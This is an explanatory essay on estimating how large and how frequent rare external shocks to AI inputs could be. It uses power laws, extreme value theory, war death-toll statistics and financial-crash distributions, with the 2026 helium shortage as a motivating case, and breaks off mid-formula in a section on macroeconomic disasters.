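# Estimating how large a rare shock to AI progress could be: power laws, extreme value theory and the peso problem

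## Rare shocks, their frequency and their severity

AI inputs are the chips, electricity, money and skilled people that AI development depends on, and the materials needed to supply them. Forecasters usually extrapolate the recent growth of these inputs and leave out events that could cut them. Most of the methods for estimating how large such an event could be come from insurers, hydrologists and scholars of war, who worked on versions of the question long before anyone trained a large AI model.

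A shock is an event from outside AI development, such as a war, an earthquake, a blackout or a financial crisis, that abruptly cuts an AI input. A laboratory's decision to pause training is not a shock, however much it slows progress, because it comes from inside the field, and the history of wars and earthquakes cannot be used to estimate how often laboratories will pause. A slow rise in the price of electricity is not a shock either, because an ordinary trend forecast can include it.

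The helium shortage of 2026 fits the definition. Iranian drones and missiles hit Qatar's Ras Laffan industrial complex on 28 February, and by 2 March the operator, QatarEnergy, had halted production there and declared force majeure, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Qatar had produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025. Chip plants have no good substitute for the gas, which they use to cool silicon wafers and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. In November 2026, Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* still reported that about 30% of the world's supply had been cut off since the start of the war.

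### Splitting the estimate in two

Estimating the danger requires a frequency, the expected number of shocks a year above a stated size, and a severity, the size of one shock in a stated unit. Insurers make the same distinction. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open actuarial textbook, treats the number of claims and the size of a claim in separate chapters, then combines them in the collective risk model. In this model, the year's total loss is the sum of N claims, where N and the size of each claim are random. If the number and the sizes are independent, the expected total is the expected number of claims times the mean claim size.

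The assumption that frequency and severity are independent can fail. *Regression for Copula-linked Compound Distributions with Applications in Modeling Aggregate Insurance Claims* (2019) tested it on insurance claims by local government bodies from 2009 to 2011 and found a significant negative association between the frequency and size of claims. For shocks to AI inputs, the association could plausibly be positive. A big war may also cause blackouts and a financial crisis, in which case multiplying average frequency by average severity would underestimate the total.

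The severity of a shock also depends on what one measures and over what period. The Qatari outage removed roughly 30% of world helium supply. Hindustan Times' *Iran War Chokes Off Helium Supply Critical for AI* reported that the damage had cut Qatar's annual helium exports by 14% and could take up to five years to repair. It also reported that the American supplier Airgas had told one customer to expect no more than half its normal monthly demand. None of these figures measures lost chip output, since many chip makers would not feel the shortage at once.

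Suppose we measure a shock's severity by the delay it causes, meaning how many months the stock of AI computing power falls behind the path it would have followed without the shock. In this invented example, shocks that cause at least one month of delay arrive once every five years on average, and half of them cause at least two months. Both an exponential model and a 1/x model fit these numbers. In the exponential model, the chance that one of these shocks causes at least x months of delay is 2^−(x − 1), so it halves with each additional month. In the 1/x model, the chance is 1/x, so it halves each time the delay doubles.

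| Delay of at least | Exponential model: share of shocks | Exponential model: average wait | 1/x model: share of shocks | 1/x model: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% | 10 years | 50% | 10 years |
| 6 months | 3.1% | 160 years | 17% | 30 years |
| 12 months | 0.05% | about 10,000 years | 8.3% | 60 years |
| 24 months | 0.00001% | about 42 million years | 4.2% | 120 years |

The two models have the same shock frequency and median severity, but a shock that delays progress by a year or more is a once-in-a-lifetime event under the 1/x model and very unlikely under the exponential model. If shocks arrive independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), the chance of at least one such shock in the next ten years is about 15% under the 1/x model and 0.1% under the exponential model. The models also differ in their return levels, the sizes that shocks exceed on average once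 in a stated number of years. The hundred-year level is 20 months under the 1/x model and 5.3 months under the exponential model, while the thousand-year levels are 200 months and 8.6 months respectively.

Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, removed the attack on New York of 11 September 2001, which killed 2,749 people, from a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2007. They then fitted three different tails to the remaining attacks with ten or more deaths and calculated how likely at least one attack as deadly as the one they had removed had been over the whole period. A log-normal tail (one in which the logarithm of the size follows a normal distribution) gave 11%. A stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power law, gave 19%, and a power law gave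 30%. Statistical tests could not establish which of the three fitted best.

The models' estimates differ by a factor of three, whereas those in the invented example differed by factors of hundreds or more. The gap is smaller because all three real candidates were fitted to the same large set of attacks and followed nearly the same curve over the range of the data. They diverged only beyond that range, and the target was more than five times the size of the largest attack left in the sample.

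The risk of a large shock depends on how often events occur as well as how severe they are. For the decade 2012–2021, Clauset and Woodard held the power-law tail fixed and varied only the number of deadly attacks a year. The chance of another attack as large as the one on New York was 12% with 400 attacks a year, 46% with 2,000 and 94% with 10,000. A shock estimate can therefore be wrong because of an error in either frequency or severity, even if the other is fitted well.

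### Heavy tails and power laws

The survival function of a quantity is the probability that it reaches or exceeds a given value x. The two "share of shocks" columns in the table above are survival functions. *Complex systems approach to natural language* (2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed when its survival function falls more slowly at large x than any exponential does. The 1/x model, the log-normal and the stretched exponential are heavy-tailed by this definition, but the normal distribution is not.

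Power laws and most other common heavy-tailed distributions are subexponential. If two independent losses from such a distribution add up to an enormous total, by far the most likely explanation is that one was enormous and the other ordinary. The damage in a very bad decade therefore comes mostly from its single worst shock, and an analyst who estimates the moderate shocks perfectly may still badly misestimate the decade's total damage.

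The power law is the heavy tail that matters most for what follows. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, write its density as

p(x) = ((α − 1)/x_min) (x/x_min)^−α, for x ≥ x_min and α > 1.

Here x_min is the size at which the power law starts, α is the tail exponent, and the factor in front makes the total probability equal one. A lower α means a heavier tail. Few real quantities follow a power law over their whole range, so most claims concern only the tail, the part above x_min. Adding up the density from x to infinity gives the survival function:

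Pr(X ≥ x) = (x/x_min)^−(α − 1).

The exponent has dropped by one, which causes a lot of trouble later. The 1/x model is the case with x_min = 1 month and α = 2. Doubling the size multiplies the probability by 2^−(α − 1), whether from one month to two or from fifty to a hundred. Newman proves in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that only a power law behaves this way at every scale.

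The mean of such a distribution is the integral of each size times its density, a product proportional to x to the power 1 − α. If α is above 2, the integral converges and the mean is x_min (α − 1)/(α − 2). If α is 2 or less, the integral grows without limit as larger sizes are included, so the mean is infinite. The variance involves the square of x, which raises the power in the integral by one, so it is finite only when α is above 3.

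Newman explains that when a distribution has an infinite mean, every actual sample still has a finite average, but this average is no guide to the next sample. Eventually a value turns up that is large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones. For shocks with an infinite mean loss, the average loss in the historical record is therefore a poor estimate of what to expect, even when the record is accurate.

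Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and other very large observations, uses a different measure of tail weight, the shape parameter ξ. It is also the shape parameter of the generalised Pareto distribution, the standard model for the amounts by which observations pass a high threshold. For a power law, the conversion is

ξ = 1/(α − 1).

ξ describes how fast the largest observed shock grows as the record gets longer. Newman shows that the largest of n observations from a power law grows roughly as n^(1/(α − 1)), or n^ξ. If ξ = 1, the largest shock in a record ten times as long is typically ten times as big.

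| α | ξ | Mean | Variance | Share of shocks at least 10 times x_min | Growth of the typical largest shock when the record is 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | infinite | infinite | 32% | 100 times |
| 2 | 1 | infinite | infinite | 10% | 10 times |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 x_min | infinite | 1% | 3.2 times |
| 4 | 0.33 | 1.5 x_min | 0.75 x_min² | 0.1% | 2.2 times |

Anyone who takes an exponent from the literature has to check whether it describes the density or the survival function. *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues, 2018) gives the same conversion but writes γ for the density exponent and reserves α for the survival exponent, which is one lower. A published value of 1.5 can thus describe a tail with no finite mean, if it is the density exponent, or a much milder tail, if it is the survival exponent. In the second case the density exponent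 is 2.5 and the mean is three times x_min.

### Quiet runs and sudden giants

Human height is very far from following a power law. Newman notes that the tallest and shortest adult men on record were 272 cm and 57 cm tall, a ratio of less than five. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, about 1.7 metres. Nearly 60,000 Americans would then be about as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 would be about as tall as a giraffe, and one would be about as tall as the Empire State Building. Some 180 million would be only 17 cm tall.

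Then he lines them up in random order and walks along the line. For long stretches he passes only tiny people, and a walker who kept a running average would grow steadily more confident that people are tiny. Then he reaches someone so tall that the average jumps. The tiny people and the giant all came from the same fixed distribution, and chance alone set their order.

Clauset finds that the sizes of wars follow this pattern. He warns that when α is below 3, running averages and variances can swing for so long that the swings look like trends. The same is true of any heavy-tailed shock, so a long calm or a single disaster is only weak evidence that the risk has changed.

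In the invented example, 50 years without a large shock is only weak evidence that such shocks are rare. Under the 1/x model, shocks that delay AI progress by a year or more happen once every 60 years on average, so the chance of seeing none in 50 years is about 43%. Under the exponential model, the chance is above 99%. Fifty years without one therefore favours the exponential model by a factor of only 2.3, although the two models differ by a factor of 170 on how often such shocks happen. Someone who initially thought the models equally likely would still give the 1/x model a probability of about 30%.

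### Why the tail is hard to pin down

Large shocks are rare, so there are few observations of the tail of the distribution. Newman gives the standard error of an estimated α as roughly (α − 1)/√n, where n counts only the observations above x_min. A century with one such shock every five years provides 20 observations. If the true α is 2, the standard error is then 0.22, and the estimate could easily be 1.8, which implies an infinite mean, or 2.2, which implies a mean of six times x_min.

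That formula assumes that the tail is a power law. Voitalov and colleagues argue that no hypothesis test can confirm this from a finite sample if the definition of a power law allows for the small deviations found in real data. However large the sample, some power-law distributions can produce data that look as if they came from another kind of distribution, and vice versa. They recommend running several sound estimators and checking whether the results agree, which is sensible, but agreement falls well short of proof.

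Losses may also have a ceiling. The thousand-year level in the 1/x model is 200 months, or nearly 17 years of delay, and it is reasonable to doubt that the formula holds for delays that long. No shock can remove more than all of the world's helium or destroy more chip plants than exist. Newman mentions that some tails are cut off because the quantity has a maximum. A ceiling makes the mean finite for any α. But if the tail is heavy enough, the mean depends on where the ceiling lies, which is hard to estimate from losses far below it. The unit matters here too, because a lost share of chip output can't exceed 100%, while a delay in months has no obvious limit.

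The frequency of an event that has never happened is the hardest to estimate. Sometimes smaller events can be used instead. Clauset and Woodard repeated their estimate using only attacks from before September 2001 and got a similar probability for an attack on that scale. This works if the same process generates small and large events. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch argue in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) that this is true of terrorism, because a single distribution describes attacks of very different sizes. Nobody can check this for a war that closes most of the world's advanced chip plants. Such a war may follow the same distribution as blackouts and helium shortages, or it may have separate causes, in which case no amount of data on smaller disruptions would reveal its frequency. Economists call the resulting bias the peso problem, which arises when a rare event that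 matters is missing from the sample or appears in it too seldom.

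## How the death tolls of wars are distributed

Battle deaths are a poor measure of how much computing power would be lost in a war, but the counts go back two centuries. Scholars have long used them to argue about how likely another very large war is, and the same methods and disputes come up for other kinds of shock.

The English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson began this work in the 1940s with data on wars from 1820 to 1945. According to Clauset, Richardson claimed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars start according to a Poisson process, with the same chance of a new war every year. Scholars now call this power law Richardson's law.

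Together, the two claims describe how often wars occur and how severe they are. They also make the model stationary, meaning its rules do not change over time. If the model is right, long periods of peace and clusters of terrible wars both happen by chance.

### Fitting a power law to data

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the density of a power law is a straight line with slope −α. Since the end of the 19th century, researchers have often estimated α by fitting a line to a histogram on such axes. Clauset and colleagues tested this method in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* by drawing 10,000 numbers from a power law with α = 2.5. Lines fitted to histograms of these numbers gave estimates of α between 1.2 and 1.5, with calculated errors far too small to reveal the mistake. The true distribution has a finite mean, but these estimates imply an infinite one.

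Their own procedure uses maximum likelihood, which picks the α that makes the observed sizes most probable. For n observations at or above a threshold x_min, the estimate is

α̂ = 1 + n / Σ ln(x_i / x_min).

The sum adds up how far each observation lies above the threshold on a logarithmic scale. A statistics blog at the University of Oslo points out that if sizes follow a power law, their logarithms follow an exponential distribution. So estimating α means estimating the average of an exponential distribution, which is easy if the threshold is right.

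A threshold that is too low brings in observations that do not follow the power law, and these bias α. One that is too high wastes good data. The procedure tries each candidate threshold in turn, fits α to the observations above it, and then measures the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

D = max |S(x) − P(x)|, for x ≥ x_min.

S is the cumulative distribution of the observations above the threshold and P is the fitted power law's, so D is the largest gap between the two curves. The procedure keeps the threshold with the smallest D.

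The best-fitting power law may still fit badly, so the researchers check it with a bootstrap test. They generate thousands of artificial data sets of the same size as the real one. Each artificial value is drawn from the fitted power law with a probability equal to the share of real observations in the tail. Otherwise, it is picked at random from the real observations below the threshold. The researchers repeat the whole fit on every artificial data set and record its D. The p-value is the share of artificial data sets with a larger D than the real one. They reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less, because the real data then lie further from a power law than chance would explain.

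A high p supports the power law, but only weakly when the sample is small. When Clauset and colleagues drew samples of 100 or fewer values from a log-normal and an exponential distribution, the average p was above 0.1. The test usually failed to rule out a power law, even though none of the samples came from one.

The final step compares the power law with rival distributions. For each rival, the researchers divide the power law's likelihood by the rival's and take the logarithm, so a positive value favours the power law. Vuong's test then divides this value by its expected random variation. If the result is close to zero, the data are not enough to tell which distribution fits better.

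Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measured by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring nations. They found α = 1.7 ± 0.2, with 70 wars in the tail and p = 0.20. The comparison ruled out an exponential tail, but the log-normal and the stretched exponential both fitted slightly better than the power law, though the differences could easily be due to chance. Of the 24 data sets they tested, only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* gave truly convincing support for a power law over all the alternatives.

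### Two centuries of interstate wars

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) applied these methods to the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. The data come from the Correlates of War project, which counts only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The median war caused about 7,900 battle deaths, and the Second World War caused 16,634,907.

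The procedure put the threshold at 7,061 deaths, which left 51 wars in the tail. Clauset reports α = 1.53 ± 0.07 and p = 0.78, so the test does not reject Richardson's law for these wars. An α of 1.53 corresponds to a ξ of about 1.9 and an infinite mean.

The Second World War was some 2,400 times as deadly as a war at the threshold, but it contributes only about 8% of the sum in the formula for α because the formula uses logarithms. Leaving it out and keeping the same threshold would raise α only to about 1.57. The estimate depends mainly on the many wars that killed tens or hundreds of thousands of people.

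New wars began every 1.91 years on average. The Poisson process also passed its test, but with p = 0.13, only just above the cut-off, and it may not hold for particular rivalries. In *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) found that the time between the end of one conflict and the start of the next between the same two states follows a power law, so conflicts between a given pair tend to come in clusters separated by long gaps. Pooling many pairs of states can hide this clustering, so both findings may be correct. A forecaster therefore can't estimate the risk of one particular war, such as a war over the main chip-producing region, simply by taking a share of the global rate.

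The exponent of 1.53 applies to whole wars, and the exponent for single attacks or battles is quite different. In *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria*, Abdou and Johnson (2026) fitted power laws to the deaths in each violent event of those two conflicts from 2023 to 2025. They mostly found α between 2.5 and 3.5, although they did not test whether another distribution would fit better. Someone who used 2.5 for whole wars would wrongly conclude that the mean death toll is finite. The exponent therefore has to be estimated from the same kind of event as the shock in question.

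### The chance of another war on the scale of the Second World War

The fitted model gives a chance per century in three steps. First comes the share of tail wars that would be at least as deadly as the Second World War:

(16,634,907 / 7,061)^−0.53 ≈ 0.0163.

A new war every 1.91 years makes about 52 wars a century. Since 51 of the 95 wars are in the tail, we should expect about 28.1 tail wars a century. Multiplying this by 0.0163 gives an expected 0.46 wars of this size per century. Under a Poisson process, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.46, or about 0.37.

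This answer is very sensitive to α. The table shows the same calculation for several values of α. Of these, 1.46 and 1.60 are one standard error below and above the estimate, and 1.37 and 1.76 are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

| α | Share of tail wars at least as deadly as the Second World War | Expected number per century | Chance of at least one per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.37 | 5.7% | 1.59 | 80% |
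| 1.46 | 2.8% | 0.79 | 55% |
| 1.53 | 1.6% | 0.46 | 37% |
| 1.60 | 0.95% | 0.27 | 23% |
| 1.70 | 0.44% | 0.12 | 12% |
| 1.76 | 0.27% | 0.08 | 7% |

An error of 0.17 in α is enough to lower the estimated chance from 37% to 12%. Even assuming that the tail is a power law and nothing has changed since 1823, the data are compatible with any chance from 7% to 80%.

Clauset's own figure is 0.43 ± 0.01. His simulation keeps the historical starting dates of the 95 wars and gives each war a size picked at random from the 95 observed sizes, with repeats allowed, without using the fitted power law. Each pick has a 1 in 95 chance of being the Second World War, so the chance of at least one such pick among 52 wars is 1 − (94/95)^52, or about 0.42. The figure of 0.37 is lower because the fitted power law implies an average of 0.83 wars of this size in a record of this length, whereas the actual record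 contains one.

The real risk is much more uncertain than the ±0.01 suggests, because the record contains only one such war in 181 years. If such wars arrive as a Poisson process, the usual 95% confidence interval for their rate corresponds to a chance per century of between 1% and 95%. The simulation also cannot produce a war larger than the largest in the record. If the Second World War were removed from the record, the simulation would put the chance of a war on that scale at zero, while the power law, refitted without it, would still give about 29%.

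Extrapolating a power law has the opposite weakness, because it sets no upper limit on deaths. At α = 1.53, it gives a 13% chance per century of a war with ten times the battle deaths of the Second World War, or about 166 million. War deaths can't exceed the world's population, which is why Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb cap them in their estimates.

### The long peace

Few large wars between states have begun since the Second World War, a pattern that historians call the long peace. Clauset counts a war as large if it is in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Ten large wars began between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, compared with five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. Interstate wars overall did not become rarer (38 have begun since 1946), so if something changed, it was mainly their size.

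Clauset ran his simulation many times to see whether luck could explain the pattern. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a 64-year stretch with five or fewer large wars, and 11% contained a 27-year stretch with ten or more. By this standard, neither the long peace nor the violence before it was unusual.

The 62% figure counts quiet stretches anywhere in the 181 years, which is the right comparison if we noticed the long peace only because it was quiet. It is too high if there was already a good reason to expect a change in 1945, such as the invention of nuclear weapons. If large wars arrive as a Poisson process at their average rate over the whole record, the chance of five or fewer in a 64-year window chosen in advance is about 15%, which is much lower than 62% but still unremarkable.

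Clauset then asked how much longer the peace would have to last before luck became a poor explanation. He extended the simulated histories beyond 2003 and assumed that real large wars would keep occurring once every 12.8 years. About 100 more years would have to pass before 95% of the simulated histories contained more large wars than real history. If no large wars occurred after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. Clauset gives a range of 100 to 140 years in the original paper. In Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, he adds that the wait might be somewhat shorter in a model that included where wars happened, who fought them and why.

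This result reflects the test's limited power as much as the risk of war, since a test that needs another century of data to detect a halving in the rate of large wars would miss many real improvements. Clauset acknowledges that his model can rule out only a dramatic change in the forces that produce wars. He describes the stability of the record as a mystery, given how much populations, states and weapons have changed. He suggests that large wars may have become less common among the European powers but more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, the global record could look stable while the risk in any one region changed a great deal. The regional risk is the one that matters for a supply chain that depends on chip plants in a few places.

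### Other curves fit as well

Critics of Clauset's argument have challenged the power law itself. They reran his fit on the Correlates of War data and got nearly the same result, with α = 1.51 above a threshold of 6,525 deaths and p = 0.63. They then used Vuong's test to compare the power law with other distributions. The power law tied with the log-normal (Z = −0.33) and did slightly, but not decisively, better than the exponential (Z = 1.6).

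The critics also fitted many kinds of curve to all 95 wars, including those below the threshold, and ranked the curves by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a measure of poor fit that adds a penalty for each extra parameter. The generalised gamma distribution, a flexible curve with three parameters, ranked first with a score of 2,140. The power law came 11th with 2,174 and the log-normal 13th with 2,188. A common rule of thumb is to dismiss any model that scores more than 14 points above the best, and the power law scores 34 above it.

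The AIC result does little to undermine Clauset's claim of a power law, which covers only wars with more than 7,061 deaths. He reports that smaller wars depart from a power law, so another curve will naturally fit the full set better. The tie with the log-normal is a more serious problem because it concerns the tail directly, and the two curves can diverge for events larger than any on record, as they did for terrorist attacks.

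The Correlates of War project mostly counts wars between states that Britain and France recognised, so it leaves out many conflicts outside Europe. Jason Lyall's Project Mars database includes conventional wars fought by any political body with a capital, a taxed population and an army, whether or not a European power recognised it. Even with this broader data, the critics could not separate the power law from the log-normal. The power law's AIC was only 4 to 8 points worse than the best curve's, depending on whether they used low or high estimates of deaths, so it remained a plausible description of the whole range.

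The critics argue that even if the tail is a power law, Clauset's methods could miss a large change in α. They drew 200 samples of 50 wars each from power laws with different exponents, all starting at 1,000 deaths. When the true α was 1.7, about 15% of the samples gave an estimate below 1.6, which most researchers would regard as consistent with 1.53. Only 17 wars since the Second World War lie above the fitted threshold, far fewer than the 50 in each sample. With 17 observations and a true α of 1.7, the standard error is 0.17, so a rise from 1.53 to 1.7 after 1945 would be only one standard error, and no test could reliably detect it.

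Such a rise would greatly change how often the largest wars occur. With a threshold of 1,000 deaths, wars that kill more than 10 million people are 10,000^0.2, or about 6.3, times as common at α = 1.5 as at α = 1.7. The critics' simulation gave a ratio of 8.7, but their 10,000 draws at α = 1.7 should have included only about 16 wars of this size, so random variation can easily explain the difference. Either ratio supports their argument that failing to find a change in the tail is weak evidence that the risk of a huge war has stayed the same.

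### Has the distribution changed?

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller sided with Clauset in his book *Only the Dead* (2019). He preferred to measure a war's size relative to the populations of the countries fighting it, and found no change in the power law. He concluded that a war deadlier than either World War was "not at all unlikely" within his readers' lifetimes. The objection about small samples also applies to his work. He treats the absence of evidence for a change as a reason to expect the old risk to continue, which is a sensible default but doesn't show that the risk is unchanged.

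Other statisticians did find changes. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) looked in the same series of 95 wars for a change-point, a date at which the distribution of battle deaths shifts, and found evidence of one. They had more data because they modelled the sizes of all the wars rather than only the extreme tail. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, developed methods for finding several change-points in heavy-tailed data and tested them before applying them to wars. They found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the World Wars, and also around the 1830s and 1994.

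These findings are less at odds with Clauset's than they seem. A shift in the sizes of ordinary wars can be clear in 95 observations while the far tail remains uncertain. The added statistical power comes from assuming that small and large wars belong to one distribution, so that a change in small wars is evidence about large ones. Clauset's threshold avoids that assumption but leaves very few wars to compare.

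The answer also depends on the break date and on which wars are included. Moving the supposed break from 1945 to 1950 brings the test closer to rejecting the hypothesis of no change, and adding civil wars leads to a formal rejection. Clauset objects to adding them because they have different causes and produce fewer very large death tolls. Choosing a date after looking at the data also makes a change easier to find, unless the test corrects for that choice.

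Researchers also disagree about whether to adjust for population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) examines the risk of dying in battle instead of the number of deaths, which makes sense if the question is whether life has become safer. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so much in 200 years that dividing by it almost always produces a decline, even if wars kill as many people as before. He sees little evidence that the sizes of wars grow in proportion to population. Neither measure is clearly right for estimating damage to AI inputs, because a blockade could stop chip exports with few deaths.

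None of this gives a firm reason to choose α = 1.53 over 1.7 for the coming decades. The long-run record alone implies about a 37% chance per century of a war on the scale of the Second World War. Someone who thinks the tail became somewhat lighter after 1945 could defend 12%. The data don't show which figure is right, so a careful estimate should include both.

### How a small war becomes a large one

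A fitted curve doesn't explain why some wars grow so large. A mechanism that produces a heavy tail would give some reason to extrapolate beyond the record, which curve-fitting alone does not. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) looked for such a mechanism in the yearly death tolls of wars from 1946 to 2008. A war can become large by starting with intense fighting, by lasting a long time or by escalating along the way.

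They describe each war by its deaths in the first year, x₁, and a series of escalation factors. Each factor is one year's deaths divided by the previous year's:

λ_t = x_(t+1) / x_t.

A factor of 2 means that the fighting became twice as deadly, and a factor of 0.5 means that it became half as deadly. The total death toll of a war that lasts T years is then

X = x₁ (1 + λ₁ + λ₁λ₂ + … + λ₁λ₂…λ_(T−1)).

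Since the factors multiply, two or three years of strong escalation can turn a minor war into a very large one. If a war kills 1,000 people in its first year and the yearly death toll then grows tenfold in each of the next two years, it will have killed 111,000 people by the end of its third year.

The data contain 1,415 escalation factors from 188 civil wars. In 44% of cases the death toll did not change from one year to the next. Much of this is probably an artefact, because the database often divides a war's total evenly among its years. The remaining factors follow a double Pareto distribution, which has one power-law tail for increases and a mirror-image tail for decreases. A tenfold rise is therefore about as likely as a tenfold fall. The tail exponent is about 2, so the probability of very large jumps is not negligible. In a typical year of war, the fighting has around a 10% chance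 of becoming at least twice as deadly and around a 1% chance of becoming at least ten times as deadly.

Clauset and colleagues tested whether this is enough to explain the death tolls of civil wars by simulating them. For each simulated war, they randomly picked a duration, a first-year death toll and a series of escalation factors from the historical values. The simulated totals closely matched the real ones, and so did the relationship between a war's length and its size. A version without escalation, which multiplied the first year's deaths by the number of years, produced too few wars with 1,000 to 100,000 deaths.

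The match is good evidence that escalation matters, since the researchers did not adjust any parameter to get it. But it is not an independent prediction, because the simulation's inputs came from the same wars whose totals it reproduced. The simulation tested whether those inputs could be recombined at random without losing the pattern.

Once a civil war kills more than about 500 people a year, it tends to become less deadly the following year. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including the limited population of a single country and the limited resources of rebel groups. They found no such tendency in interstate wars, where governments can tax, conscript and call on allies. A large interstate war seems as likely to escalate further as a small one.

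This could explain why civil wars have a lighter tail. The Correlates of War project has counted 191 civil wars since 1946, which killed about 21,000 people each on average, and 38 interstate wars, which killed about 93,000 each. The civil wars lasted longer (3.5 years against 2.1), so duration cannot explain the difference. If the shock to AI progress is a war between major powers, nothing obvious would stop it from escalating until the countries run out of people, weapons or the will to fight.

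The evidence for interstate wars is weaker. The researchers had only 97 escalation factors from 18 such wars. These were statistically indistinguishable from the civil-war factors, but such a small sample could hide a large difference. The researchers tried to reproduce the death tolls of the 95 interstate wars since 1823 by using the civil-war factors, removing the tendency of large wars to de-escalate, and multiplying the first-year deaths by 20. The result came close but contained slightly too few of the largest wars. Applying two escalation factors per year instead of one gave a better match.

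These adjustments are plausible, but the researchers chose them knowing what result the model had to produce. Several other versions worked about as well, including one with three factors per year. The exercise shows that escalation can generate Richardson's law and that a model without it fails. It does not establish how fast interstate wars escalate, which someone would need to know to forecast the largest ones.

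The mechanism also does not settle whether death tolls follow a power law or a log-normal distribution. Multiplying random factors together would produce roughly log-normal death tolls if every war lasted the same large number of years, but wars vary in length, which changes the shape of the distribution. The tail of the model therefore depends on the longest wars and the most extreme factors, and there are few examples of either.

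The model's forecasts are correspondingly wide. In simulations of civil wars beginning in 2025, most death tolls in each country fell between 1,000 and 1,000,000. The most common toll was around 50,000 in China or India and around 10,000 in the United States or Nigeria. Interstate wars lack the tendency to calm down that limits death tolls in civil wars, so a low toll in the first months of a war between major powers would be little reassurance that the final toll would be low.

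## How financial losses and economic contractions are distributed

A financial shock can cut AI investment without damaging any chip plants. Researchers can use share prices and national accounts to estimate how large such a shock could be. There are millions of share price observations, but most price falls are small and brief. National accounts record falls in output and consumption that last for years, but they contain only a few hundred large ones, many of which happened in the same few crises. The sizes of market crashes and economic contractions also follow different distributions.

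### Market crashes and the inverse cubic law

In *Inverse Cubic Law for the Distribution of Stock Price Variations*, Gopikrishnan, Meyer and colleagues measured how the market values of the 1,000 largest American companies changed in every five-minute period of 1994 and 1995. This gave them about 40 million returns, or proportional price changes. They divided each return by the standard deviation of that company's returns, so a value of 10 means a move of ten standard deviations.

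Between 2 and 100 standard deviations, the survival function falls roughly as 1/x³, a pattern physicists call the inverse cubic law. The fitted exponents were 3.1 for rises and 2.84 for falls. These are survival exponents, so α is about 4. The variance is therefore finite, but the fourth moment (the average of the fourth power) is infinite, so estimates of the variance converge slowly even in large samples.

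Under the cubic law, a move twice as large is eight times (2³) as rare. Suppose a market falls by 5% or more in a day once every two years. It should then fall by 10% or more once every 16 years and by 20% or more once every 128 years. A normal distribution with the same frequency of 5% falls would produce a fall of 10% or more about once in a million years.

The pattern also appears in the S&P 500 index, where Gopikrishnan and colleagues found exponents close to 3 from 1984 to 1996, and in India, where *The Power (Law) of Indian Markets* found the same for individual shares and a share index. Earlier work had suggested that emerging markets have thinner, exponential tails. But Watorek, Kwapień and Drożdż (2021), in *Financial Return Distributions*, review many exceptions and conclude that the pattern is too irregular to be called a law. The survival exponent for individual American companies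 ranges from about 2.5 to 4, which would put the average wait for a 20% fall in the example above between 64 and 512 years.

The period over which one measures returns matters even more. In data from 1926 to 1995, the power law held for single companies over periods of up to 16 days and for the S&P 500 over periods of up to four days. Over longer periods, the distribution slowly approached a normal one. In data from 1998 and 1999, the cubic pattern already broke down for returns measured over hours. Watorek and colleagues suggest that trading has sped up, so that an hour in a modern market contains as much activity as several days once did. In their own data from 2017 to 2020, the cubic law still fit returns well over periods of up to a few minutes. The daily example is therefore probably too pessimistic for a modern market, and it is not a sound basis for predicting a slump that lasts two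 years.

A good explanation of the cubic law would help settle how far to extend it. Xavier Gabaix and colleagues proposed one based on the trades of large institutional investors. They assumed that the survival function of trading volume V falls as V^−1.5 and that a trade moves the price in proportion to √V. A price move of at least x then requires a volume proportional to x², and the probability of such a volume falls as (x²)^−1.5, or x^−3. The physicists J. Doyne Farmer and Fabrizio Lillo objected to both assumptions, arguing that volumes do not follow a power law and that prices respond to volume more weakly than a square root, in a way that differs between markets and even between shares. Other researchers attribute the large moves to herding, in which investors buy because they see the price rising and assume that others know something. According to *Towards Realistic and Interpretable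 Market Simulations* (2025), no earlier work had measured how much each mechanism contributes.

A crash matters for AI investment only if prices stay low long enough to change what companies spend. The outbreak of COVID-19 had an enormous effect on financial markets, but Watorek and colleagues describe the effect as short-lived. The cubic law is good evidence that sudden crashes are far more common than a normal distribution would imply, but it provides little information about how often a crash leads to years of scarce funding.

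### Contractions of whole economies

Barro and Jin (2011), in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters*, studied these longer losses by looking for every fall of at least 10% in consumption per person in 24 countries and in gross domestic product (GDP) per person in 36 countries. The records start between 1870 and 1914 and end in 2006. They found 99 falls in consumption and 157 in GDP, measuring each from peak to trough, however many years it took. The average fall was a little over 20% and lasted about three and a half years. The largest were 68% for consumption and 74% for GDP.

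A fall b, written as a fraction, cannot exceed 1, so a power law for b would have to stop somewhere. Barro and Jin avoided this problem by working with

z = 1/(1 − b),

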